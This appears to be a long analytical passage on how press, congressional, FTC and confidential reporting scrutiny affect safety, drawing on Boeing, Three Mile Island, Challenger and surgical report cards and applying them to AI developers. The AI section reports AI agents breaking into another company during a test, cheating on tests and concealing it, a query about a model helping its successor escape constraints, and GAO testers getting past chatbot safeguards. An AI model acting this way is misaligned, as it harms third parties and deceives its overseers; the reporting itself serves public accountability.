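More recent studies broadly support these findings and add that companies may respond by changing what they say. *When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that American firms were more likely to exaggerate their environmental performance after a local newspaper closed, especially large firms with good reputations. In China, a study summarized by CERDI (2025), a French research centre, linked a more negative tone in environmental news to lower pollution. The study suggests that the news worked by alarming the public and putting pressure on companies and governments. If so, publicity can work partly through officials even where the press is not free, but the association doesn't show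 which came first.

### What reporters miss

A crash is news, but many of the conditions that lead to disasters, such as corroding valves, unfilled posts and postponed maintenance, build up too gradually to be news on any particular day. Coverage can also pressure organizations to take risks, as when reporters mocked NASA for delaying shuttle launches.

Another problem with relying on insiders is that a company can reduce leaks without becoming safer. It can restrict who sees a safety analysis, or punish one employee to keep the others quiet. Fewer stories will then appear, which outsiders may mistake for improvement. Engineers who spoke to Gates about Boeing withheld their names to protect their jobs, even after a crash had shown that their concerns were justified.

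Newspapers also have fewer people to do this work. The United States lost nearly 3,500 newspapers and more than 270,000 newspaper jobs in the two decades to 2025 (Poynter, 2025). Over the following year, almost three papers closed each week (Local News Initiative, *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss*, 2026). The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26, to 238, the largest annual increase in at least five years. In southern Illinois, a 130-mile stretch across five counties now has essentially no local journalism.

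Heese and colleagues found the largest effects where few other papers remained, so further closures could do the most harm there. But they studied only dailies, so their estimate may not apply to a small weekly like the one that first published Keswani's warnings.

Newspapers that survive often lose the reporters who would read an inspection report. Zach Metzger, who directs Northwestern University's research on local news, said that crime and sports are the only specialist beats left at many small papers (quoted by reportearth in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2024*). National newspapers can still investigate a company as prominent as Boeing or a leading AI developer, but some are shrinking too. The Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists in early 2026 (reportearth, *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*).

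## What do legislative investigations achieve, and how does Congress's scrutiny of AI companies compare?

A congressional committee can compel a company to answer its questions, whereas The Seattle Times could only ask Boeing about the 737 MAX. Committees have used this power to learn things about hazardous industries that reporters and regulators had missed. Their most productive inquiries took a year or more of staff work, but so far Congress has mostly sent AI companies letters and held hearings about them.

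### Hearings and investigations

A hearing is a public session that usually lasts a few hours. Members typically get about five minutes each to question witnesses, who have often rehearsed with lawyers. An investigation is mostly staff work done out of public view. Over several months, lawyers and specialists collect documents, interview employees and compare what they say with the documents. Large investigations usually include hearings, but a committee can hold a hearing without investigating. Its members then have little evidence to check a witness's answers against.

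Congress's main investigative tool is the subpoena, an order to produce documents or to testify. If someone refuses, Congress can hold them in contempt, but it usually needs prosecutors or a court to enforce the order, which can take months or years. Committees therefore tend to start with a letter, and companies often comply because they know a subpoena could follow. A letter from the minority party carries less weight because the majority controls subpoenas and hearing schedules.

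Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, but knowingly lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath. The oath therefore probably matters less than whether staff have documents that would expose the lie. Staff can also question employees in private for a whole day and keep a transcript. The committee can publish its findings, including messages the company would rather keep secret. Congress can also rewrite the law or change the regulator's budget, which no other outside watchdog can do.

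### After Three Mile Island

At least half a dozen inquiries followed the accident at Three Mile Island. The best known was the President's Commission, which President Carter appointed two weeks after the accident. It had 12 members and is often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In May 1979, Congress passed a resolution that let the commission issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. The commission's staff took more than 150 formal depositions, and the commission reported at the end of October.

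The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more authority. The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that December.

Congress's own inquiries took longer. A Senate subcommittee under Gary Hart opened hearings in April 1979 and published its staff's report in mid-1980. The House Interior Committee, under Morris Udall, focused more narrowly on what the plant's managers had told state and federal officials on the first day. Its staff concluded in *Reporting of Information Concerning the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the managers had failed to pass on information they understood to be relevant to how serious the situation was. NRC investigators had concluded a couple of months earlier that nobody had intentionally withheld information.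 Both findings depend on what a few people understood during a confusing day, and neither can be proved from the documents alone. But without the House inquiry, the public would have had only the regulator's more lenient conclusion.

The main law was a June 1980 act authorizing the NRC's budget. It raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and tied new operating licences to emergency planning. It also let the NRC accept a power company's own emergency plan where local government had not produced an adequate one. That provision later let the owner of the Shoreham plant seek a licence despite Suffolk County's refusal to adopt an emergency plan.

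Nobody can say how much each inquiry improved safety, because so many ran at once and the NRC was also rewriting its rules on its own initiative. Congress clearly deserves credit for the larger fines and the commission's subpoena power, because only Congress could have authorized either.

### The House inquiry into the 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, chaired by Peter DeFazio, began investigating the 737 MAX in March 2019, after the second crash. Over 18 months, it held five public hearings, interviewed about two dozen Boeing and FAA officials, and collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It published its findings in a 238-page report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

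The records showed what people at Boeing and the FAA had known, which the newspaper's sources could only partly describe. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down, activated by mistake. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and it did not share the result with the FAA.

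After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years if nobody fixed the software. The FAA relied on a warning to pilots to reduce the risk while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the analysis. The committee published the estimate at a hearing in December 2019, and the FAA's administrator had to answer questions about it in public.

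Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified to both chambers that October, and the board removed him in December. The hearings damaged him, but the aircraft had been grounded for nine months by then, which was enough reason to remove him.

Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report, but members of both parties supported the law that followed, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and how they could fail. The FAA must approve the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. The act also created a panel of outside experts to examine safety culture at companies like Boeing.

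This inquiry is about as good as legislative scrutiny gets, but it still came late. The first crash killed 189 people without prompting a comparable investigation. Weeks before that crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. This was a factory failure, and the committee had concentrated on design and certification. Congress had at least ensured a follow-up by creating the expert panel, which reported a month later that some Boeing employees still doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation.

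### Do hearings change how companies behave?

Little research addresses this question directly. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) found that problems at federal agencies were less likely to recur when a committee had held an oversight hearing about them. But agencies, unlike most companies, depend on Congress for their budgets.

Two studies suggest that companies respond to the threat of a law by changing their behaviour or their reported figures. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) found that when price controls seemed likely in the early 1990s, the drug makers with the most to lose were more likely to take steps to forestall them, such as limiting price increases, at least for a while. *Political Cost Incentives for Earnings Management in the Cable Television Industry* (Key, 1997) found that cable companies appeared to use accounting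 choices to make their profits look smaller while Congress was considering regulating their prices. Neither study involved safety, where it is even harder for outsiders to tell a change in behaviour from a change in reporting.

Critics often call hearings theatre, and members have a motive to perform. In *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Ju Yeon Park scored House members' speeches in committee hearings and found that those who grandstanded more tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election. Members are not known to gain votes for investigative work such as reading 600,000 pages of records. A theatrical hearing can still do some good if executives prepare by asking their own staff awkward questions, much as managers at Diablo Canyon did before inspections, though they can also prepare by rehearsing their answers.

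Public attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern surges after an alarming event, then declines as people discover how much a solution would cost. Attention to the 737 MAX followed this pattern to some extent. Under the 2020 act, the FAA could not certify new aircraft after two years unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing missed the deadline for two versions of the MAX, and Congress exempted them in December 2022 in return for other safety improvements. The compromise may have been sensible, but far fewer people were paying attention than in 2019.

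### AI hearings from 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. The senators were mostly friendly and had no internal OpenAI documents to ask about. Congress created no such agency. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and safeguards for it, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). By June 2026 Altman was urging Congress to fund testing rather than require approval of models.

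In September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from former insiders, including William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI. He testified that for long periods, weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. The subcommittee did not subpoena the security reviews and access records that an investigator could have used to check this claim, so the public had only his testimony.

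The 2025 hearings on chatbots and children came closer to changing what companies did. In September, parents whose teenage children had died after long exchanges with chatbots testified in the Senate, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in November. On the day of the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and restrict what its chatbot would discuss with minors. In October, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, said it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with them. Both companies also faced lawsuits from families and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, so the hearings were only part of the pressure. It probably helped that the victims were identifiable and their parents could describe the harm without inside information from the companies.

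### Congress and the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins by its own models. Legislators reacted quickly, though informally at first. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

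House Democrats sent three letters on August 10. They sent OpenAI and Anthropic 23 questions, due August 24, and asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to hold hearings with the companies' chief executives under oath. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, pointed out that a minority cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. The companies could therefore choose how fully to answer.

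In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He wanted internal communications, technical details and the reasoning behind the company's decisions. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had each published a report on the breach in August, but Hawley complained that OpenAI had withheld important details and that the outside investigators had had limited visibility (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity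 agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, described in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators how the agents had cheated on their tests and spent days trying to conceal it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests models, called the recent incidents "warning shots". The other witnesses were a law professor, a former OpenAI researcher and an executive from an industrial security firm.

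The senators learned a good deal, but their witnesses had studied OpenAI from outside, and the hearing took place the day before the company's answers were due. The House committee investigating Boeing could confront its chief executive with the company's own records. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that legislators did not know how many incidents had gone unreported, and he could not find out from a hearing like this one. A lawsuit might reveal more. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the break-in, and if a court lets the case proceed, the group may be able to obtain documents that Hawley only requested.

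The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, conducted the closest thing to a technical investigation after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine how criminals could misuse commercial AI. Its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026, according to WGAU's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). All four produced plans for attacks in the United States within 12 hours. At least one refused some requests at first, but the investigators got around its safeguards. They then checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting the places named, and found some errors. The GAO published the results in November with the companies' replies, which mostly said that they were still improving their safeguards.

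The GAO didn't need permission to test these products, because anyone can use them. That made the test hard for companies to control, and it produced evidence that a legislator can understand. But this method only works for products already on sale. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own testing, where an investigator posing as a customer would not have seen it.

| Inquiry | Documents compelled? | Sworn testimony? | Technical staff work? | What followed |
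|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman hearing, May 2023 | No | Yes | No | No licensing law |
| Former insiders, September 2024 | No | Yes | No | A bill to protect AI whistleblowers |
| Chatbots and minors, September 2025 | No | Yes, from parents and experts | No | Companies restricted minors' use, under pressure from several directions |
| House Democrats' letters, August 2026 | No | No | No | Written questions that the companies were free to ignore |
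| Hawley's inquiry and hearing, September 2026 | No, requested by letter | Yes, by the committee's usual practice, but not from OpenAI | No, though METR presented its own work | OpenAI pointed to its published report |
| GAO tests, November 2026 | No | No | Yes, on public products | Hearing planned for January 2027 |

Political control explains part of this record. Republican leaders in the outgoing Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to pass laws restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold subpoena power from January 3, 2027. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks.

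But the outgoing Congress was willing to question a technology executive at length when the subject was national security. Three House committees arranged transcribed interviews with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, for December 1 and with the company's general counsel for the next day, to examine whether Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that legislators have promised for 2027, and in late November many of those also concerned Nvidia. With a long list of targets, the new majority may have few staff to spare for examining how an AI developer isolates its tests.

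### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

By autumn 2026 the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, was using compulsory powers that Congress had not used. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. The FTC can ask a court to enforce them. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC had confirmed the subpoenas and had opened the investigation that summer.

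On October 26 the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency did not name them (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Altman could decline Hawley's invitation without legal consequences, but an executive who ignores the FTC's demand may have to justify the refusal in court.

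The FTC has stronger powers than a senator writing a letter, but they cover unfair or deceptive practices, such as advertising safeguards that a company's own records show it did not have. Those powers could be a useful check on what developers promise, but they are poorly suited to a case in which a model breaks into another company during a private test, because nobody was misled into buying anything. The agency also generally keeps the documents it collects confidential while it investigates, so journalists and researchers may learn nothing for years. By contrast, the House committee published Boeing's records, so engineers and other manufacturers could study them.

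Congress's scrutiny may also be politically motivated. Anthropic warned investors that it was likely to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and the demand for its executives' testimony arrived on the day it was pitching its shares to them. Curi thought the focus on the company appeared to confirm the warning. OpenAI, however, received the same kind of demand for documents, and both companies had disclosed serious incidents. Politically motivated investigators can still find real faults, as nuclear intervenors sometimes did. But if a company's treatment depends on its relations with the administration, careful work on safety would do little to protect it. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

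### Does Congress need a disaster first?

Congress may have scrutinized AI companies only lightly because it investigates disasters, and AI has not yet caused one on the scale of the 737 MAX crashes. The Boeing case fits this explanation well, since even the first crash did not prompt a congressional investigation.

It fits Three Mile Island less well. Congress ran several inquiries into that accident even though it released little radiation. But the accident also ruined an expensive reactor, and well over 100,000 people left their homes while television crews filmed. They were frightened, and they had representatives in Congress. The Hugging Face break-in frightened specialists, but most voters could easily have missed it. Congress seems to respond to visible alarm, which is only loosely related to the actual danger.

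The usual reply is that the 2026 incidents were near misses, which other industries investigate without waiting for deaths. Operators of American nuclear plants must telephone the NRC within hours of certain safety events, and aircraft operators must immediately report some serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl were usually well known beforehand and that organizations failed to act on them. They recommend that AI developers examine themselves critically after near misses. They also reject talk of existential risk from AI, so people can accept this argument without believing that AI threatens humanity.

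The argument is persuasive, but near misses are harder to assess in AI than in nuclear power, which weakens the comparison. NRC analysts take an event, such as a failed pump, and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. They class the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Nobody can do this calculation for an AI agent that broke into a company, because there is no agreed list of the further failures that would have turned the break-in into a catastrophe. People will therefore disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or an embarrassing mistake in setting up a test.

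That uncertainty is a reason to investigate such incidents more closely, since each one is a rare chance to learn which safeguards failed and which worked. Lawmakers have been slow to treat them this way. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but three of the four kinds it defines involve actual harm. In October 2026 a White House task force co-chaired by the FTC's chairman announced a broader requirement that AI companies report incidents immediately and fix the cause. If those reports stay in government files, as the warning from Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island, a congressional committee may be the only outsider able to get them released.

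## When does outside scrutiny make an organization less safe?

Pilots, surgeons and engineers usually know about their own close calls before anyone else does. They may not report them if they expect a reporter, a lawyer or a senator to use the report against them. The organization then knows less about its own weaknesses, and a congressional committee has no report to obtain. This is one kind of defensive response, a reaction to scrutiny that protects an organization's reputation or legal position and may reduce what it learns from its failures. Researchers have documented such responses in several industries, though it is not always clear that outside scrutiny caused them.

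### Fear of blame

Scott Sagan made the best-known version of this argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his history of near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide for accident investigators, quotes his view that "the politics of blame, however, make learning very difficult". UNESP's *Origens dos acidentes*, a teaching summary of Sagan's book, lists three ways this happens: people deny responsibility, report too little, and afterwards reconstruct what happened.

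People can give a misleading account of events without lying. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. The guard set off an alarm that rang the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin. Pilots there started taking off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them. A commander could truthfully report that faulty wiring had nearly launched nuclear weapons, or that an alert officer had prevented an accident. Someone who fears blame will prefer the second account, and the wiring may then go unrepaired.

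However, the nuclear forces Sagan studied worked in great secrecy, so their members mostly feared blame from their own superiors rather than outsiders. Keeping the public out did not make them open about mistakes. *The Limits of Safety* therefore supports the narrower claim that scrutiny does harm when it gives managers more reason to punish people who admit mistakes.

Fear of blame is only one reason people conceal problems. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a review of more than 500 disasters in which people had often suppressed signs of danger. The reviewers identified over thirty causes, including pressure for short-term profit and managers who did not want bad news. Because the review covered only disasters, it can't be used to estimate how often organizations conceal problems and have no accident.

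### The airline survey that NASA withheld

In 1998 NASA, which does research on aviation as well as spaceflight, began developing a survey to measure how often things go wrong on ordinary flights. Interviewers questioned about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 private pilots between April 2001 and December 2004, according to Griffin (2007), in *Statement of Michael D. Griffin*, testimony by NASA's administrator. A source told the Associated Press that bird strikes, near collisions in flight and runway intrusions were at least twice as common in the survey as in the government's other records (Beamish (2007), in *NASA refuses to disclose pilot survey on air safety*).

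The news agency spent 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act. A senior NASA official, Thomas Luedtke, refused, partly because release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of, the air carriers". NASA also told its contractor to delete the data from its computers. After the story appeared in October 2007, Griffin told Congress that he regretted Luedtke's wording and that NASA had kept master copies. He agreed to release the data by the end of the year, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology (2007).

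NASA had started holding back results well before the request. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008) traces this to 2003, when FAA officials saw early results and distrusted them because the rates were so high. For example, the survey suggested that about 909 flights a year landed without tower clearance, whereas pilots had voluntarily reported 530 over the previous year. NASA and the FAA agreed to publish nothing until working groups had reviewed the results. The groups met only twice and never agreed on whether the data were valid.

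The FAA had some reason to doubt the survey. The GAO pointed out that several pilots could report the same event (Nextgov's *Air Safety Survey Back to Drawing Board*, 2009), so a near collision between two airliners might produce up to four reports. The survey also combined such different kinds of flying that researchers could not link events to a type of aircraft, according to a National Research Council assessment described by General Aviation News (2009). But the GAO considered the basic design appropriate (*Aviation Safety*, 2009), and outside statisticians could have started working on the flaws years earlier.

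NASA did publish more than 16,000 pages on New Year's Eve 2007, but they were hard to decipher (SpaceNews). NASA had removed details such as the aircraft model to protect the pilots' anonymity, and this seriously limited any analysis of trends, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*.

NASA gave fear of the public's reaction as one of its reasons for secrecy, so this defensive response is unusually well documented. But the agency also doubted the data and had a promise to keep to the pilots. It released nothing until it faced more scrutiny, from a news agency and then Congress.

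### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how sick the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the data don't include. Suppose the formula gives a frail patient a 10 percent risk of dying when the surgeon correctly judges it to be 20 percent. A surgeon who operates on ten such patients will lose two on average, twice the predicted number, so refusing them improves the surgeon's score.

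Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons did this. They could not simply look at people who had surgery, because surgeons choose them. They followed elderly patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks, an emergency that surgeons cannot select for, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They treated patients who had also been in hospital the year before as the sicker group. Counting the report cards from 1993 in both states, the changes in percentage points were:

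| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.1 | +0.8 |

The extra operations all went to healthier patients. Sicker patients also had less angioplasty, the main alternative to surgery, and did worse afterwards. The share who returned with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4 percent, which is a large increase. The effect on deaths is less certain, because it was small and statistically insignificant when Dranove and colleagues treated New York's report cards as starting in 1991. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals.

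The death rate fell among patients who had surgery, so the report cards would have looked successful to anyone who considered only those patients. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Later evidence is more favourable to publication. Ben Bridgewater and colleagues reported in 2007 that death rates after bypass surgery in north-west England had fallen since publication began, with no sign that surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients. Jonathan Kolstad found in 2013 that Pennsylvania's surgeons improved after learning how they compared with their peers, mostly out of professional pride rather than to win more patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, finds modest improvements in some outcomes but continuing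 reluctance to take on high-risk cases. In one survey, 90 percent of surgeons wanted individual results collected but not published (*The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*).

### Did ridicule launch Challenger?

The space shuttle Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, after several postponements, and broke up in flight, killing its crew of seven. The night before, the CBS newsreader Dan Rather had called the latest postponement a "red-faces-all-around" delay. Richard Smith, who directed the launch site, later complained that the press had treated every delay as a sign of incompetence, and that this was bound to affect people.

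The direct cause was the failure of a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of a booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA on a conference call that evening that the seal might fail in the cold. Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April (Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*). Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

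The evidence that ridicule influenced this decision is weak. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, questioned the main participants under oath and concluded that nobody outside NASA had pressed for a launch. It blamed poor communication and a flight schedule that NASA could not sustain. The most senior officials involved in the decision had the most reason to worry about the evening news, but they never heard about Thiokol's objection, so they could not have chosen to override it.

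In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal because shuttles kept returning safely. By her account, the managers on the call were following their usual rules for judging evidence, and the engineers' data looked unconvincing by those rules. She rejected the idea that the launch was a reckless gamble made under pressure.

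Vaughan did think outsiders played a role, but their influence was slower and mainly political. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights, and it depended on Congress and the White House for money. Staff came to take the resulting pressure for granted. Press mockery may have added to that pressure, but nobody has been able to measure how much.

Reporters focused on delays because anyone could see them. The seals had failed in nine earlier incidents (Cooke, 2003, *Learning from Incidents*), but nobody outside the organization was asking about them. If journalists had known about those failures, their questions might have given the engineers some support.

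### Answering critics with paperwork

An organization can also respond to critics by producing documents that have little to do with its work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some of these "fantasy documents". They are plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control, and they serve mainly to persuade outsiders that the disasters can be controlled. One of Clarke's examples is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound. Alyeska, the pipeline company, had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Alyeska's response barge was out of service and took about 14 hours to arrive.

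Deadlines set by outsiders can also turn investigations into a formality. England's former national policy normally gave hospitals 60 working days to investigate a serious incident and submit a report. *Closing investigations*, a study of that policy, concluded that rigid timelines could favour finishing the investigation over learning from it. A deadline is an obvious thing for outsiders to ask for and easy to check, but a hospital can meet it with a report that recommends more training and leaves the underlying problem alone.

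This response is more likely when staff have little respect for the people demanding accountability. i2Insights' *Accountability and adapting to surprises* quotes research in which such demands backfired when staff considered them intrusive or uninformed about the real work.

### Reports without punishment

Most hazardous industries have tried to solve this problem by separating public accountability from error reporting. Courts, regulators and the press hold people publicly responsible for accidents and violations, while protected reporting systems let staff describe errors and near misses confidentially or with limited immunity from punishment. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a similar separation within companies, where safety teams generally do not tell line managers what staff have reported or use it for discipline.

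The leading example, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over in April 1976.

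The system works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened. Their name is on a section that NASA can detach.
2. Analysts read the report and may telephone the writer for details.
3. They send back the section with the name on it, stamped with the date, as proof that the person filed a report.
4. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it, without revealing who reported it.
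5. They remove identifying details and add many of the reports to a database that anyone can search.

The FAA may not use a report to punish its writer, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a reported violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the writer filed within ten days and this was their first violation in five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

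The pilot survey offered no such immunity, which is one reason NASA worried that somebody might identify the pilots. But the survey was meant to track whether flying was becoming more dangerous, which the reporting system cannot do. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report. Outsiders can learn from the database which hazards exist, but not which airline is worst.

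### Who else does confidentiality protect?

The nuclear industry keeps even more from the public. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body the industry created after Three Mile Island, regularly sends each plant a team of specialists, many of them from other companies. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It tells the company its grade and shares the grades with other chief executives at a private meeting, but does not publish them.

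INPO reasons that people speak more freely to visiting colleagues if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A public grade would also give companies a reason to argue over every point, because the grade could affect their share price or help an intervenor. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that the private meeting put real pressure on executives, who disliked being embarrassed in front of their peers and knew that one company's accident could ruin them all. Insurance adds some financial pressure, because a plant's premium depends partly on its grade.

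Critics of nuclear power tried to get these files released. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for reports on plant events that INPO had given the agency in confidence. In the resulting case, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that agencies could withhold commercial information that companies had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish. NASA relied on the same rule when it refused to release its survey of pilots.

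Confidentiality also protects people who are doing a bad job. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner in January 1988, and the company's top two executives left soon after the letter became public. By then, residents had lived near the plant for years without being told that the industry considered it badly run.

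The objection is even stronger in medicine. Private comparison works only if someone is willing to act when a colleague ignores the results. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, doctors had raised concerns about deaths among children having heart surgery, but the profession failed to deal with them. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died there between 1991 and 1995 than expected at a typical unit. Leivaditis and colleagues cite the case as a failure of professional self-regulation.

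Confidentiality is easier to defend for individual reports than for an organization's overall record, because a pilot who fears punishment can choose not to report a mistake. Publishing a hospital's death rate suppresses less information, since deaths are hard to leave unrecorded, though publishing it can still change which patients the hospital accepts.

### What determines whether scrutiny helps?

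The most important factor is whether an organization suffers more for disclosing a problem than for hiding it. Stronger scrutiny can make concealment more profitable, as in the earlier example of a company weighing a shortcut. Outsiders can counter this by reacting more harshly to a fault they discover themselves than to one the company reports, as the NRC did at Diablo Canyon. This is difficult because no single group controls how journalists, investors and politicians react.

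Scrutiny also does less harm when everyone knows in advance which events lead to punishment. The aviation system protects honest mistakes but not crimes or deliberate rule-breaking, so pilots can roughly predict whether they will be punished. If outsiders treat every near miss as a violation, staff will stop reporting them. But a company that can label any violation a near miss can use the protection to avoid responsibility.

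Outsiders also need some way to distinguish a frank organization from an unsafe one. Suppose one airline has 50 close calls a year and its pilots report 40, while another has 200 and its pilots report 20. A newspaper that counts reports will call the first airline more dangerous, and that airline's managers will learn to discourage reporting. Official indicators can mislead in a similar way. *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the NRC stopped judging plants' management directly in the 1990s and relied on numerical indicators, after inconclusive research and resistance from the industry. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that corrosion had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, and the NRC began to take account of safety culture again.

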